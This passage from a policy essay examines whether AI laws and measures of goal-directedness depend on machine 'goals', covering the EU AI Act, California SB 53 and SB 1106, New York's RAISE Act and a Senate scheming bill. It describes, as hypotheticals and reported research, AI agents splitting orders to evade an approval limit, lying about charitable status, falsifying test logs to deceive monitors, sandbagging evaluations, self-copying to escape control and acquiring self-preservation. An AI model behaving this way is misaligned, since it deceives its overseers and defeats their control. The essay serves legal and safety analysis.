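Under the definition, somebody designed the algorithm and somebody gave it the goal, so a court could ask whether those people built a program to rank plans by predicted long-run results. A deflationist could accept that as a description of a training method, even though "prefers", "expects" and "goal" sound like a goal realist's vocabulary.

The time horizon also has a technical counterpart. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards by a fixed factor at each step. A reward 50 steps away counts for about half of one percent as much as an immediate one if the factor is 0.9, and about 95 percent as much if it is 0.999. Developers also choose when an episode ends, and nothing after that point earns reward. Cohen designed an agent that works with a person in a sealed room, and its episode ends before the door opens. However well the agent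 understands the world outside, it has no incentive to influence it, because nothing that happens there can affect its reward.

A drafter could leave out the word "goal" and cap the compute used to train a system on rewards for results that come more than 30 days after its actions, in real or simulated time. An inspector could check compliance from the reward code and the training schedule. The rule would miss a system trained on day-long tasks and then run for a year.

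Small wording changes can reopen the dispute over whether AI has goals. The think tank CFG also calls for a ban on long-term planning agents until developers prove them safe, but its description mentions "self-generated internal goals" that are not transparent to people. An inspector cannot identify such goals by reading a training schedule.

Someone can accept the definition without supporting the ban. Cohen reduces his argument to two steps: very advanced reinforcement learners will probably be extremely good at maximizing reward, and truly maximizing reward requires eliminating threats to it. A deflationist may grant the second step, since it is about the best possible strategy. But the first step is about what training produces, and anyone who thinks, with Belrose and Pope, that training produces a collection of habits has reason to doubt it.

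*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the *Science* paper, treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on goal-directedness, intelligence and "affordances", the range of actions open to a system. A permission scope limits affordances, so it still has a place in this account. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues worry that systems without malice will acquire goals nobody gave them, above all self-preservation, which helps with almost any other goal. This goes further than the 2024 definition, which mentions only a given goal. The two positions are compatible because a law can restrict a training method for what it might produce.

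The 2025 paper, however, makes the exemption for imitators harder to defend. It names imitating humans, alongside reward, as a route to dangerous self-preservation. It also explains how somebody could turn a system with no goals into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve some end and reporting back what happened. A ban that applied only to training would not cover this, so the law would also need to place a matching duty on whoever assembles the agent. Kolt has also worked on a measure that needs no theory of goals. According to Tech Policy Press, he, Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed giving AI agents IDs before deployment.

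### Would the system act differently?

If a statute restricted goal-directed systems themselves, and not just a way of training them, a regulator would need a test for identifying them. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose one in *Discovering Agents*. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had changed. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay as it was if the pipe were wider.

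The main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up where it meant to go 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent. If it tries to go left, its chance is 30 percent. An experimenter then changes the setup so that the cheese is on the right only 10 percent of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. Whether the mouse switches to the left shows whether it was choosing right because of the cheese.

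The same test could help with the two $600 orders for gloves. An examiner could remove the approval requirement, tell the agent it has been removed, and offer the agent the same $1,200 purchase. If the agent now places one order, the requirement probably explains the split. If it still places two, it may just tend to order small boxes. The examiner can run this test with a copy of the agent and a simulated supplier, without deciding what goals are.

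Under this test, Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning process as an agent because it would produce different behavior if the training environment changed. They generally do not count the trained system, which stays fixed once training ends. Similarly, a thermostat will not adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. A statute using this definition might cover a developer's training runs but not the product the developer sells. Language models are harder to classify because a fixed model can still respond to a message that the rules have changed. An examiner would have to decide whether that response counts as adapting or as following the same rule with new information.

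### A score for goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace this yes-or-no answer with a number they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. It builds on Dennett's intentional stance and measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain outcome than by assuming it chooses at random.

Suppose the purchasing agent repeatedly chooses between two approved sellers, one of them cheaper, and an examiner suspects that it aims at the lower price. She imagines a range of buyers, from one who always picks the cheaper seller to one who always picks the dearer. Each buyer is as random as possible given how often it succeeds, which is where "maximum entropy" comes in. She finds the buyer that best predicts the agent's choices and compares its predictions with coin-flipping. If the agent picks the cheaper seller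 with probability p, the best-matching buyer does too, and the score is:

ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The penalty for a prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A prediction that gives each of two options a 50 percent chance has a penalty of ln 2, about 0.69. The other two terms subtract the average penalty that remains when she uses the best match. If the agent picks the cheaper seller 90 percent of the time, that remaining penalty is about 0.33, so the score is about 0.37.

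| How often the agent picks the cheaper seller | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

An agent that always picked the more expensive seller would also score 0.69, because its behavior would be just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a negative score. The maximum score also grows with the number of choices, so an agent that picked the cheaper seller a hundred times out of a hundred would score 69. A legal threshold would therefore mean nothing unless the law also fixed the number and type of choices.

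To compute the score for a deployed model, an examiner must first decide which of its outputs count as decisions and which outcomes it might be pursuing. A record of past behavior is not enough, so she also needs a way to run other strategies in the same environment and measure their results. She can do this for two sellers with listed prices, but mostly not for an agent operating freely on the web, and even with full access the calculation may be too large to carry out.

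She does not need to know the exact goal, because the method can search a class of possible goals. But the score may be misleadingly low if the agent pursues a goal she did not think to include. A model that always gives the same output to the same input gets the highest possible score for "pursuing" its own outputs, so MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model on the text it writes is uninformative. The score can also change when conditions do. A regulator could therefore use a high score on a well-chosen outcome as evidence against a developer, but should not treat a low score as clearing the developer.

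One of their theorems applies to long-term planning. If an agent's choices can affect next month only through the state of the world tomorrow, the agent must score at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next month's. A short test could therefore put an upper limit on how strongly an agent's behavior points to a distant goal. It could not show that the agent has such a goal, since an agent that cares only about tomorrow may score just as high. The theorem also requires the examiner to account for everything about tomorrow through which the agent affects next month, which is feasible in a small simulation but very hard in a laboratory.

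### Tests on language models

A system may do badly at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's result with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

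Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random towers average 15 centimeters, the model's abilities would allow 17, and its towers average 16.5. The model gains 1.5 of the 2 centimeters it could gain over random building, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A clumsy model can score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimeters tall, and a model could measure each any number of times, with some random error each time. Everitt and colleagues first tested the component skills separately, such as estimating one block's height, and used the results to simulate a model that applied those skills fully. They then gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic four larger tasks, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs of each.

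Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and all of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a worse tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the scores closest to full goal-directedness. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. The score also differed from ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement.

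These models are now several generations old, and the tests covered a single simulated environment. A bigger obstacle to using the score in law is that it measures only how hard a model works toward the goal in its instructions. The laboratory wants a purchasing agent that checks prices twice, and a legal ceiling on this score would penalize that checking. Bengio and Cohen worry about goals that nobody wrote down, which Everitt and colleagues say they did not test for. The score also depends on the prompt. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter made it perform worse, so a developer facing a ceiling could add a discouraging sentence to the prompt before the inspection and delete it afterward.

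Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both behavior and internal activity in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids toward a goal square, with ten runs on each of ten grids for every combination of five sizes and six wall densities. The model made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids, as one would expect of something that was trying to reach the goal but had limited ability. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

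When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. On a grid with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, the model collected the key about two-thirds of the time.

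A deflationist would call this a habit triggered by the sight of a key. An interpretationist might ascribe a weak desire for keys, and a realist would want to look inside the model. Arghal and colleagues did so, using probes like those in the Othello experiment. They recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and found that the model's moves broadly fitted it. An inspector could use such a map to distinguish an agent that ignores its assigned goal from one that is mistaken about where the goal is, but not to settle whether the model wants keys.

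### Whether a legal limit could rest on these measures

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because goals can be specified at indefinitely many levels of detail. A tennis player who wins may have aimed to win, or to win by a certain margin, and the match may be consistent with either aim. The purchasing agent may be pursuing low prices, low prices from familiar sellers, or low prices until the end of the budget year. An examiner picks one of these descriptions before calculating anything, and a company's expert can pick another.

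Their other main reason is that real agents deal with other agents. If the purchasing agent turns down a good offer, it may be indifferent to price or bluffing. Telling which requires modeling what it expects the seller's agent to do and what the seller's agent expects of it, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

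A legislature could accept all of this and still use a score, because many legal limits rest on conventions. A legal blood alcohol limit, for example, doesn't depend on a theory of drunkenness. The law could specify the environment, the outcomes and the number of runs, so that two laboratories testing the same system would get about the same result. But people accept blood alcohol limits because a great deal of evidence shows that drivers above them crash more often, and no comparable evidence connects any of these scores to harm. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing their measure would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

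Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose that regulators limit agency directly by measuring it inside the model. They divide agency into three parts: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. For each part, researchers would train one probe to measure it from the model's internal activity and another to find the direction in which to shift that activity to raise or lower it. A controller would keep adjusting the activity until the measurement matched a target between −1 and 1. Regulators could then require testing, set limits for particular industries, and forbid the development of systems whose agency exceeds a ceiling.

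One advantage of the proposal is that a deceptive system could disguise its internal activity less easily than its answers. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that it still needs empirical validation. In particular, nobody has shown that a reading of 0.6 would mean the same thing in two companies' models. The second part, operating without oversight, overlaps with autonomy, which a laboratory can limit far more simply by requiring the manager's approval. Persistence can also be useful, and Boddy and Joseph would keep it high in agents that run critical infrastructure, where giving up can be the greater danger.

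Bans based on training methods and compute avoid these measurement problems but have their own. Osogami objects that many agents now get much of their reasoning ability from computation they do after training, while working on a problem, which a training threshold does not count. Extending the threshold to this computation would be difficult because an agent can store and reuse results or share the work with other agents. Cohen concedes that a ban would also stop some harmless systems, and he is not optimistic about drawing a tight boundary, but he argues that waiting for a better one is too dangerous. This argument will persuade only those who already accept his account of the incentives.

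Osogami's own proposal addresses long sequences of actions without referring to goals. He argues that any single action is probably harmless, because developers can identify and remove the harmful ones, but that nobody can be confident that thousands or millions of optimized actions in sequence are harmless. He therefore proposes that the law limit how many actions an agent may take autonomously. In the simplest version, regulators allow sequences one step longer once experience shows that sequences of a given length carry very low risk.

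The purchasing agent produced fewer than twenty weekly reports, so this limit would not have stopped them unless it also counted everything the agent did between reports. The law would also have to define an action. If the agent writes and runs a program that places 500 orders, a regulator could count one action or 500, and a company near its limit would prefer to count one.

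## Do legal definitions manage to leave goals out?

Most official definitions of AI already contain the word "goal" or "objective". One way to test whether a definition depends on that word is to delete it and check whether the definition still covers the same systems. If it does, the definition doesn't depend on goals. If it doesn't, the next question is whether a company or a court could identify the affected systems from records and observed behavior.

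Deleting a condition from a legal definition can only broaden it if a system must meet every condition, and can only narrow it if meeting one is enough.

### "Explicit or implicit objectives" in the EU AI Act

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines the AI systems that the Act covers. An AI system must be machine-based, operate with some autonomy, and infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. It must make this inference "for explicit or implicit objectives". The Act does not define AI agents separately, and the European Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient to cover them.

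The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) devote two paragraphs to the phrase about objectives. According to paragraph 24, explicit objectives are goals that a developer encodes directly, such as a cost to minimize or a reward to accumulate. Implicit objectives are goals that nobody stated but that people may deduce from a system's behavior or underlying assumptions. They can arise from the training data or the system's interaction with its environment.

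Paragraph 25 calls objectives "internal to the system" and distinguishes them from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. A company's virtual assistant might have the objective of accurately answering questions about a set of documents, while its intended purpose is to help one department with its work.

Paragraph 24 is compatible with interpretationism. In paragraph 25, "internal" only separates the task a system performs from the wider use people make of it, although the word sounds like goal realism. For example, the laboratory's purchasing agent might have the objective of keeping stock above a minimum at the lowest price and the intended purpose of saving a small laboratory's manager some work, and a deflationist can accept both descriptions.

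Deleting "for explicit or implicit objectives" from the Act's definition would bring no new systems under it. On the Commission's reading, anything that infers how to produce outputs has at least an implicit objective, because someone can always describe what its outputs tend toward. The Commission excludes systems on other grounds. Software that only follows rules people wrote is outside the definition because it doesn't infer, and a system that people operate entirely by hand is outside it because it has no autonomy. The Commission also excludes some long-established optimization methods, including linear regression. A regression minimizes a stated error, which is a clearer objective than most AI systems have. Having an objective therefore evidently isn't what brings a system under the Act.

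This result depends on the Commission's broad reading of "objectives". If the word meant goals as a realist understands them, deleting it would extend the Act to every system whose goals nobody had yet established, which might include every language model on the market. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the meaning, but it would be strange for the court to choose a reading that exempted so many of the systems the Act was written to regulate.

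Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, call Article 3(1) a functional definition and find that agents satisfy every part of it. They advise providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects. The inventory does not require a list of the agent's goals. In a footnote, they dismiss a system that changes its own goals without outside control as "the domain of science fiction". Bengio and Cohen, who worry about goals that nobody gave a system, would object to the footnote, but the inventory would be just as useful if they were right.

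California's general definition of AI, adapted mainly from one by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". Deleting the phrase there makes equally little difference.

### California's drafts of "agentic AI"

In 2026, California came close to adopting a definition of AI agents. Senator Christopher Cabaldon's SB 1106 would have defined "agentic artificial intelligence" but required very little. The state's emergency office would have had to consider such systems when analyzing threats to infrastructure, and a later draft added them to an inventory of state agencies' technology. But other statutes could have borrowed the definition. California's definition of AI appeared in 13 code sections within eighteen months of taking effect.

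The June draft covered "stochastic" AI capable of "optimizing toward multistep or abstract objectives" by dividing up or delegating tasks, of taking actions such as running code or making purchases, and of reaching beyond its own or its user's network or command shell. Deleting the phrase about objectives would hardly change which systems the draft covered, because a system that divides up a job already has a job with several parts. The word "optimizing" might exclude a few systems, since a company could argue that its agent accepts the first adequate plan instead of looking for the best one.

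Other words in the draft excluded far more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026), an analysis for a July 1 hearing, called the definition "neither simple nor broad". It quoted objections from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which supported the bill provided that legislators changed the definition. The word "stochastic", meaning partly random, describes today's language models but would exempt equally risky agents built in other ways. Because the definition required all three abilities, it would also exempt an agent that could carry out tasks and use outside services but couldn't leave its network independently.

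According to the committee's analysis, a durable definition for such cases "focuses on what a system does, rather than how it does it". Businesses and courts should be able to apply it without working through technical questions about design. It should also be broad, because a legislature can narrow a broad term for a particular statute more easily than it can expand a narrow one.

This principle counts against "stochastic" and against Cohen and colleagues' definition of long-term planning agents, which depends on how developers design a system. But the committee was discussing umbrella terms that many statutes would share, and there is good reason to describe a method of building agents in a law that bans it.

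The committee evidently thought its principle was compatible with mentioning objectives, because its suggested alternative mentions them. That definition covers AI systems made up of one or more agents that can break down tasks, adapt to changing conditions and choose or carry out actions "to achieve complex objectives". Without those last words, it would also cover agents with simple jobs, such as one that only reorders gloves. The phrase narrows the definition only because "complex" describes the job. A worse problem is that the text defines agentic AI in terms of "agents" without defining "agents".

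CAIDP proposed its own definition, which required "multiple coordinated AI agents" that did at least one of the following: worked toward a "defined goal" with little human intervention, optimized toward multistep objectives, carried out tasks, or used external tools. Deleting the references to goals and objectives would not change what the definition covers, because a group of coordinated agents that carries out tasks already qualifies. The requirement of multiple agents matters much more. It would exclude the laboratory's purchasing agent, which works alone, even though CAIDP had criticized the June draft for leaving too much out.

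The committee adopted none of these and took a new version from Cabaldon, which entered the bill on July 2. It covers an AI system that "can pursue multistep or abstract goals" by independently dividing or delegating them, that adjusts its behavior to results without waiting for a user's instruction or consent, and that can act in the world, for example by making purchases. "Pursue goals" sounds more like something a person does than "optimize toward objectives" does, but the definition would cover the same systems if it said "carry out multistep or loosely described jobs". An examiner could test an agent by telling it to keep supplies in stock, canceling a delivery, and watching whether it finds another seller. Because the definition says "can", it would cover the laboratory's agent even if the manager confirmed every order.

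The new version also dropped "stochastic" and no longer required every agent to be able to leave its network. These two changes brought many more systems under the definition than replacing "objectives" with "goals" did.

The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the privacy committee 12 to 0, but then stalled. According to GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 1106* (2026), its last recorded action came on August 13, when the Assembly's appropriations committee held it "in committee and under submission". The two-year session ended later that month, so the bill almost certainly died there. CAIDP had said it would be the first state or federal law to define agentic AI.

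### The OECD's definitions and a survey of eleven frameworks

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection based its alternative on a study of academic definitions that the OECD published in February 2026. As the committee quotes it, the OECD describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools as needed "to achieve specific goals", and adapt to changing inputs. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that break down tasks and "pursue complex objectives autonomously over extended periods".

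Deleting the specific goals from the first description doesn't change what it covers, since even a thermostat arguably fits it either way. Without the complex objectives, the second would also cover teams of agents with simple, long-running jobs. The OECD was summarizing how researchers use the terms, so it had less need than a legislature to draw an exact boundary.

Osmond and Jego object more broadly to official vocabulary. They surveyed eleven frameworks, of which only the AI Act is binding legislation. The others include guidance from British, Singaporean and New Zealand authorities, an academic paper and a press release from the Bank of Singapore. Osmond and Jego accuse many of the frameworks of anthropomorphism, or attributing human faculties such as reasoning and judgment to software that predicts the next piece of text. Guidance from New South Wales, Australia, for example, describes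 agents that "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act". They fear that such language will lead regulators to govern a system's judgment instead of its permissions.

The deletion test gives this charge mixed support. Removing "reason" and "decide" from the New South Wales guidance would make little difference, because the same software would still identify tasks and act. The word "learning", however, does affect which software is covered. The guidance defines an agent as software that "adapts continuously through learning", but Osmond and Jego point out that deployed agents normally run on a model that no longer changes. What looks like learning is usually a program adding stored text to the model's input. Read strictly, the definition would exclude most agents in use, and deleting "through learning" would include them. The problem is the word's technical meaning, and an engineer could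 determine whether a product meets it without any theory of mind.

Osmond and Jego define an agentic AI system as one that "pursues defined goals" by perceiving context, planning and executing multi-step actions, although they criticize words such as "perceiving" and "planning" in other people's definitions. Removing the goals from their definition would not change which systems it covers, which suggests that such language is less harmful than they think. A more serious fault is that the definition requires the system to be "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails", which, taken literally, means that an agent that gets around its spending limit is no longer agentic AI.

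| Definition | Words deleted | Systems that enter or leave |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(1) | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | None |
| SB 1106, June draft | "optimizing toward multistep or abstract objectives" | At most, agents that divide up tasks without optimizing enter |
| Committee's alternative | "to achieve complex objectives" | Agents with simple jobs enter |
| CAIDP's text | "toward a defined goal" and "toward multistep or abstract objectives" | None |
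| SB 1106, July draft | "goals", replaced by "jobs" | None |
| OECD, AI agents | "to achieve specific goals" | None |
| OECD, agentic AI | "pursue complex objectives" | Teams of agents with simple jobs enter |
| Osmond and Jego | "pursues defined goals" | None |

None of these definitions requires anyone to find a goal inside a machine, but the word "goals" can still cause legal trouble. American courts usually presume that every word in a statute has some effect, so a company's lawyer could argue that "goals" must exclude some systems, and call a goal deflationist to testify that the company's product has no goals. Writing "jobs" or "instructions" instead would prevent that argument without changing what the law covers.

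### Evading control and deceiving the developer

Laws on the most powerful models use words that are harder to replace, and a developer's staff will have to decide quickly, from logs and test results, whether those words apply. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it in California, and will have 72 hours in New York once that state's law takes effect.

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to developers of models whose training used more than 10^26 operations. It mainly requires them to publish information and report incidents, and doesn't limit what a model may do on its own. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single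 incident. The model must also do one of several listed things in that incident, such as "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

In ordinary speech, "evading" implies a purpose. A court could still apply the word by asking whether the model's own actions defeated an attempt to stop or restrict it. By that test, a model that copied itself to an outside server after an engineer revoked its access would have evaded control, but one that kept running because the stop button had a loose wire would not, although it would be out of control. If the law said "operating outside" control instead of "evading" it, the loose-wire case would count too. So "evading" excludes some cases, but a court can identify them from the model's conduct.

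The law's definition of a critical safety incident also includes a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The behavior must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The wording matters more here than elsewhere in the law because this kind of incident doesn't require anyone to be hurt. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators had narrowed certain other kinds of incident to those that cause harm.

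Deleting "deceptive" would make the definition cover open sabotage, such as a model switching off a monitoring program and logging that it did so. If the word stays, someone must distinguish deception from error. When a model logs a failed test as passed, the entry could be either. It looks much more like deception if conduct and records show that the model had received the correct result, that its false entries all conceal actions the monitor would have blocked, and that they stop when an examiner runs a copy of the model without the monitor.

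"To subvert" is harder to interpret because it could mean that the model aimed to defeat the monitoring or just that its techniques had that effect. Only the first reading requires a court to decide whether the model had an aim, which would reopen the dispute over machine goals. A legislature could avoid the problem by writing "deceptive techniques that subvert".

### Crimes "if committed by a human"

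SB 53 also lists conduct that has no meaningful human oversight and is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same wording (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

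The crimes the clause names depend on mental states, even though the clause appears to leave out the machine's mind. Killing a person is generally murder in California only if the killer acted with malice, which means an intent to kill or a conscious disregard for life. Theft by false pretense requires a statement that the thief knew to be false or made recklessly. If a court imagined a human with none of these mental states doing what the machine did, that human would have committed neither crime.

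The court therefore has to ask what a jury would infer about a person who had the system's information and acted as it did. Under that test, the purchasing agent's false claim of charitable status would probably count as theft by false pretense if the agent had just read that the laboratory belonged to a university, though the $120 involved is far below the statute's threshold. The test relies on a form of functional intent, and a court can apply it using only conduct and records.

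The laws don't specify what the imagined person knows, which could decide a case. A language model may have learned millions of facts in training that had no effect on what it did. If the imagined person knew all of them, almost any harmful mistake would look deliberate. A legislature could solve this by limiting the person's knowledge to the information the system received for the task and the records it consulted.

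An earlier version of New York's bill, which was before the State Legislature in 2025, referred to mental states. It covered conduct that, if committed by a human, would be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". These words limited the bill's coverage, because deleting them would have brought in offenses that require no mental state. But they classified offenses in the state's penal law, which a lawyer can look up, and didn't by themselves require an inquiry into the machine. The final version names four crimes instead and, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, replaces the term "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk".

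Changes to the words about autonomy may have mattered more. The 2025 text applied when a model acted "with limited human intervention". When the bill passed that June, the phrase was "no meaningful human intervention", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A model that a person checked once a day might have met the first description but not the second. Neither California's law nor New York's final one defines "meaningful".

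The same 2025 text also described one kind of safety incident without using mental language. The description covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", provided this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A developer could check for such behavior in its logs. But the description also covers a good deal of ordinary initiative, so whether an event counted as an incident would depend almost entirely on the evidence of risk. The final act refers to deceptive techniques instead. Deception is harder to prove, but the term identifies the behavior that worries people more precisely. A drafter who avoids every mental-sounding word may write a rule that covers far more than anyone wants.

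### Propensities in the EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to comply with parts of the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk, and an appendix distinguishes capabilities that create risk from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice Key Takeaways* gives the ability to evade human oversight as an example of a capability, and "misalignment with human intent" and "lawlessness" as examples of propensities.

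An evaluator can measure both of these propensities from behavior, even though they sound like character flaws. The intent in "misalignment with human intent" belongs to people, so she can compare what they asked for with what the system did. For lawlessness, she can count how often a system takes an illegal option when a legal one would also work.

She needs many observations, though. The false claim of charitable status proves that the purchasing agent can make such claims, but it is little evidence of a tendency to make them. To estimate how often it does, she might run 300 independent negotiations. If it lied 1 percent of the time, the chance of seeing no lies would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Seeing none would therefore be fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 percent under the conditions she tested. A court couldn't easily run this experiment itself, but it could hear from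 someone who had run it.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, has published an example company safety policy based mainly on the code. Its *Safety Security Framework* (2025) describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Engineers can test for this by trying each of these. "Resistance to goal modification" and "power-seeking behaviour" appear only as possible causes. A text arranged this way can mention what a goal realist fears without making any duty depend on proof that a model has goals.

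### "Scheming" in a Senate bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers of the largest AI systems take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deploying them. A developer that didn't comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which reproduces a text collected in February 2026, lists the bill as proposed but not enacted.

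The bill defines "scheming behavior" as behavior by an AI system to deceive its human designers or operators. This includes attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. A court could establish such an attempt from logs, since even a failed one usually leaves a trace. The definition also includes "hiding its true capabilities and objectives". Hidden capabilities are harder to prove, but conduct may be enough. If a model fails a chemistry test when it is told that a high score will delay its release, and passes the same test when it isn't told this, that is good evidence that it was hiding its ability.

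The reference to hidden objectives is the only phrase in these laws and proposals that a court could not reliably apply from conduct alone. The court would have to know the system's true objectives, which would reopen the dispute over machine goals. Conduct could help only once it began to reveal an objective, and by then the objective would no longer be completely hidden.

A similar problem arises in the bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario", which lists seven alternatives. One is that the system "pursues goals that are different from those intended" by its designers or operators. Deleting this alternative would remove very few cases, because a system with such a goal would usually also disobey its instructions, break a rule or operate beyond its intended scope, and the bill lists each of these separately. The only cases removed would be those in which a system does none of these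 things but still works toward something nobody intended. The purchasing agent that used accurate weekly reports to get its approval threshold raised may be one. Such cases most concern people who want the law to name goals, but they are also the ones in which a court can learn the least from the system's conduct.

The bill's definition of AI makes the problem worse because it covers only technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A company could argue that a system pursuing its own goals falls outside this definition, and so outside the bill. The argument is weak, since people still chose the training objective, but deleting "human-defined" would prevent it without removing any system from the definition.

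These defects would do limited harm in the bill as written, because it doesn't penalize a developer whose system schemes. The testing program would gather data on scheming, among other things, and researchers can work with a loose term while they find out what they can measure. If Congress later made scheming a ground for fines or a ban, it could strike the word "objectives" and keep the parts about capabilities, oversight and shutdown.

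## Does human approval restrain an agent in practice?

A court can find out whether a person approved a payment more easily than whether a system hid its objectives, so approval requirements appeal to people who disagree about machine goals. But a record of approval shows only that someone clicked a button, not whether they read the request.

### What the European Union and Singapore ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants but probably not an agent that buys gloves. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. They must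 also be able to stop the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

Almost nothing in the article requires anyone to approve an action beforehand. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though some police and border uses are exempt. Otherwise, the article gives a person the means to intervene but leaves open whether she will use them. It mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, but requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it.

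The duty does not apply yet. An EU regulation published in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to the European Parliament's official timeline, *AI Act*, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had finished only one, on quality management. Nannini and colleagues argue that a standard for Article 14 will have to address the gap in oversight when an agent carries out many steps by itself. Until that standard exists, companies have no official measure of effective oversight.

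Singapore's framework for AI agents is guidance, not law, but it covers approval in much more detail. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement in January, warned that people tend to over-trust a system that has worked well. The version published in May, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), suggests checkpoints for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent, and for any others that the user chooses. It counts payments as irreversible, so a laboratory that followed the list literally would need its manager to approve even small, routine purchases such as gloves.

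IMDA, the government agency that wrote the framework, also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the organization can require reviewers to write down their reasons. It should also monitor its reviewers by tracking how often they reject or change an action and how fast they answer. If no reviewer can be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

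### Four designs and what each lets through

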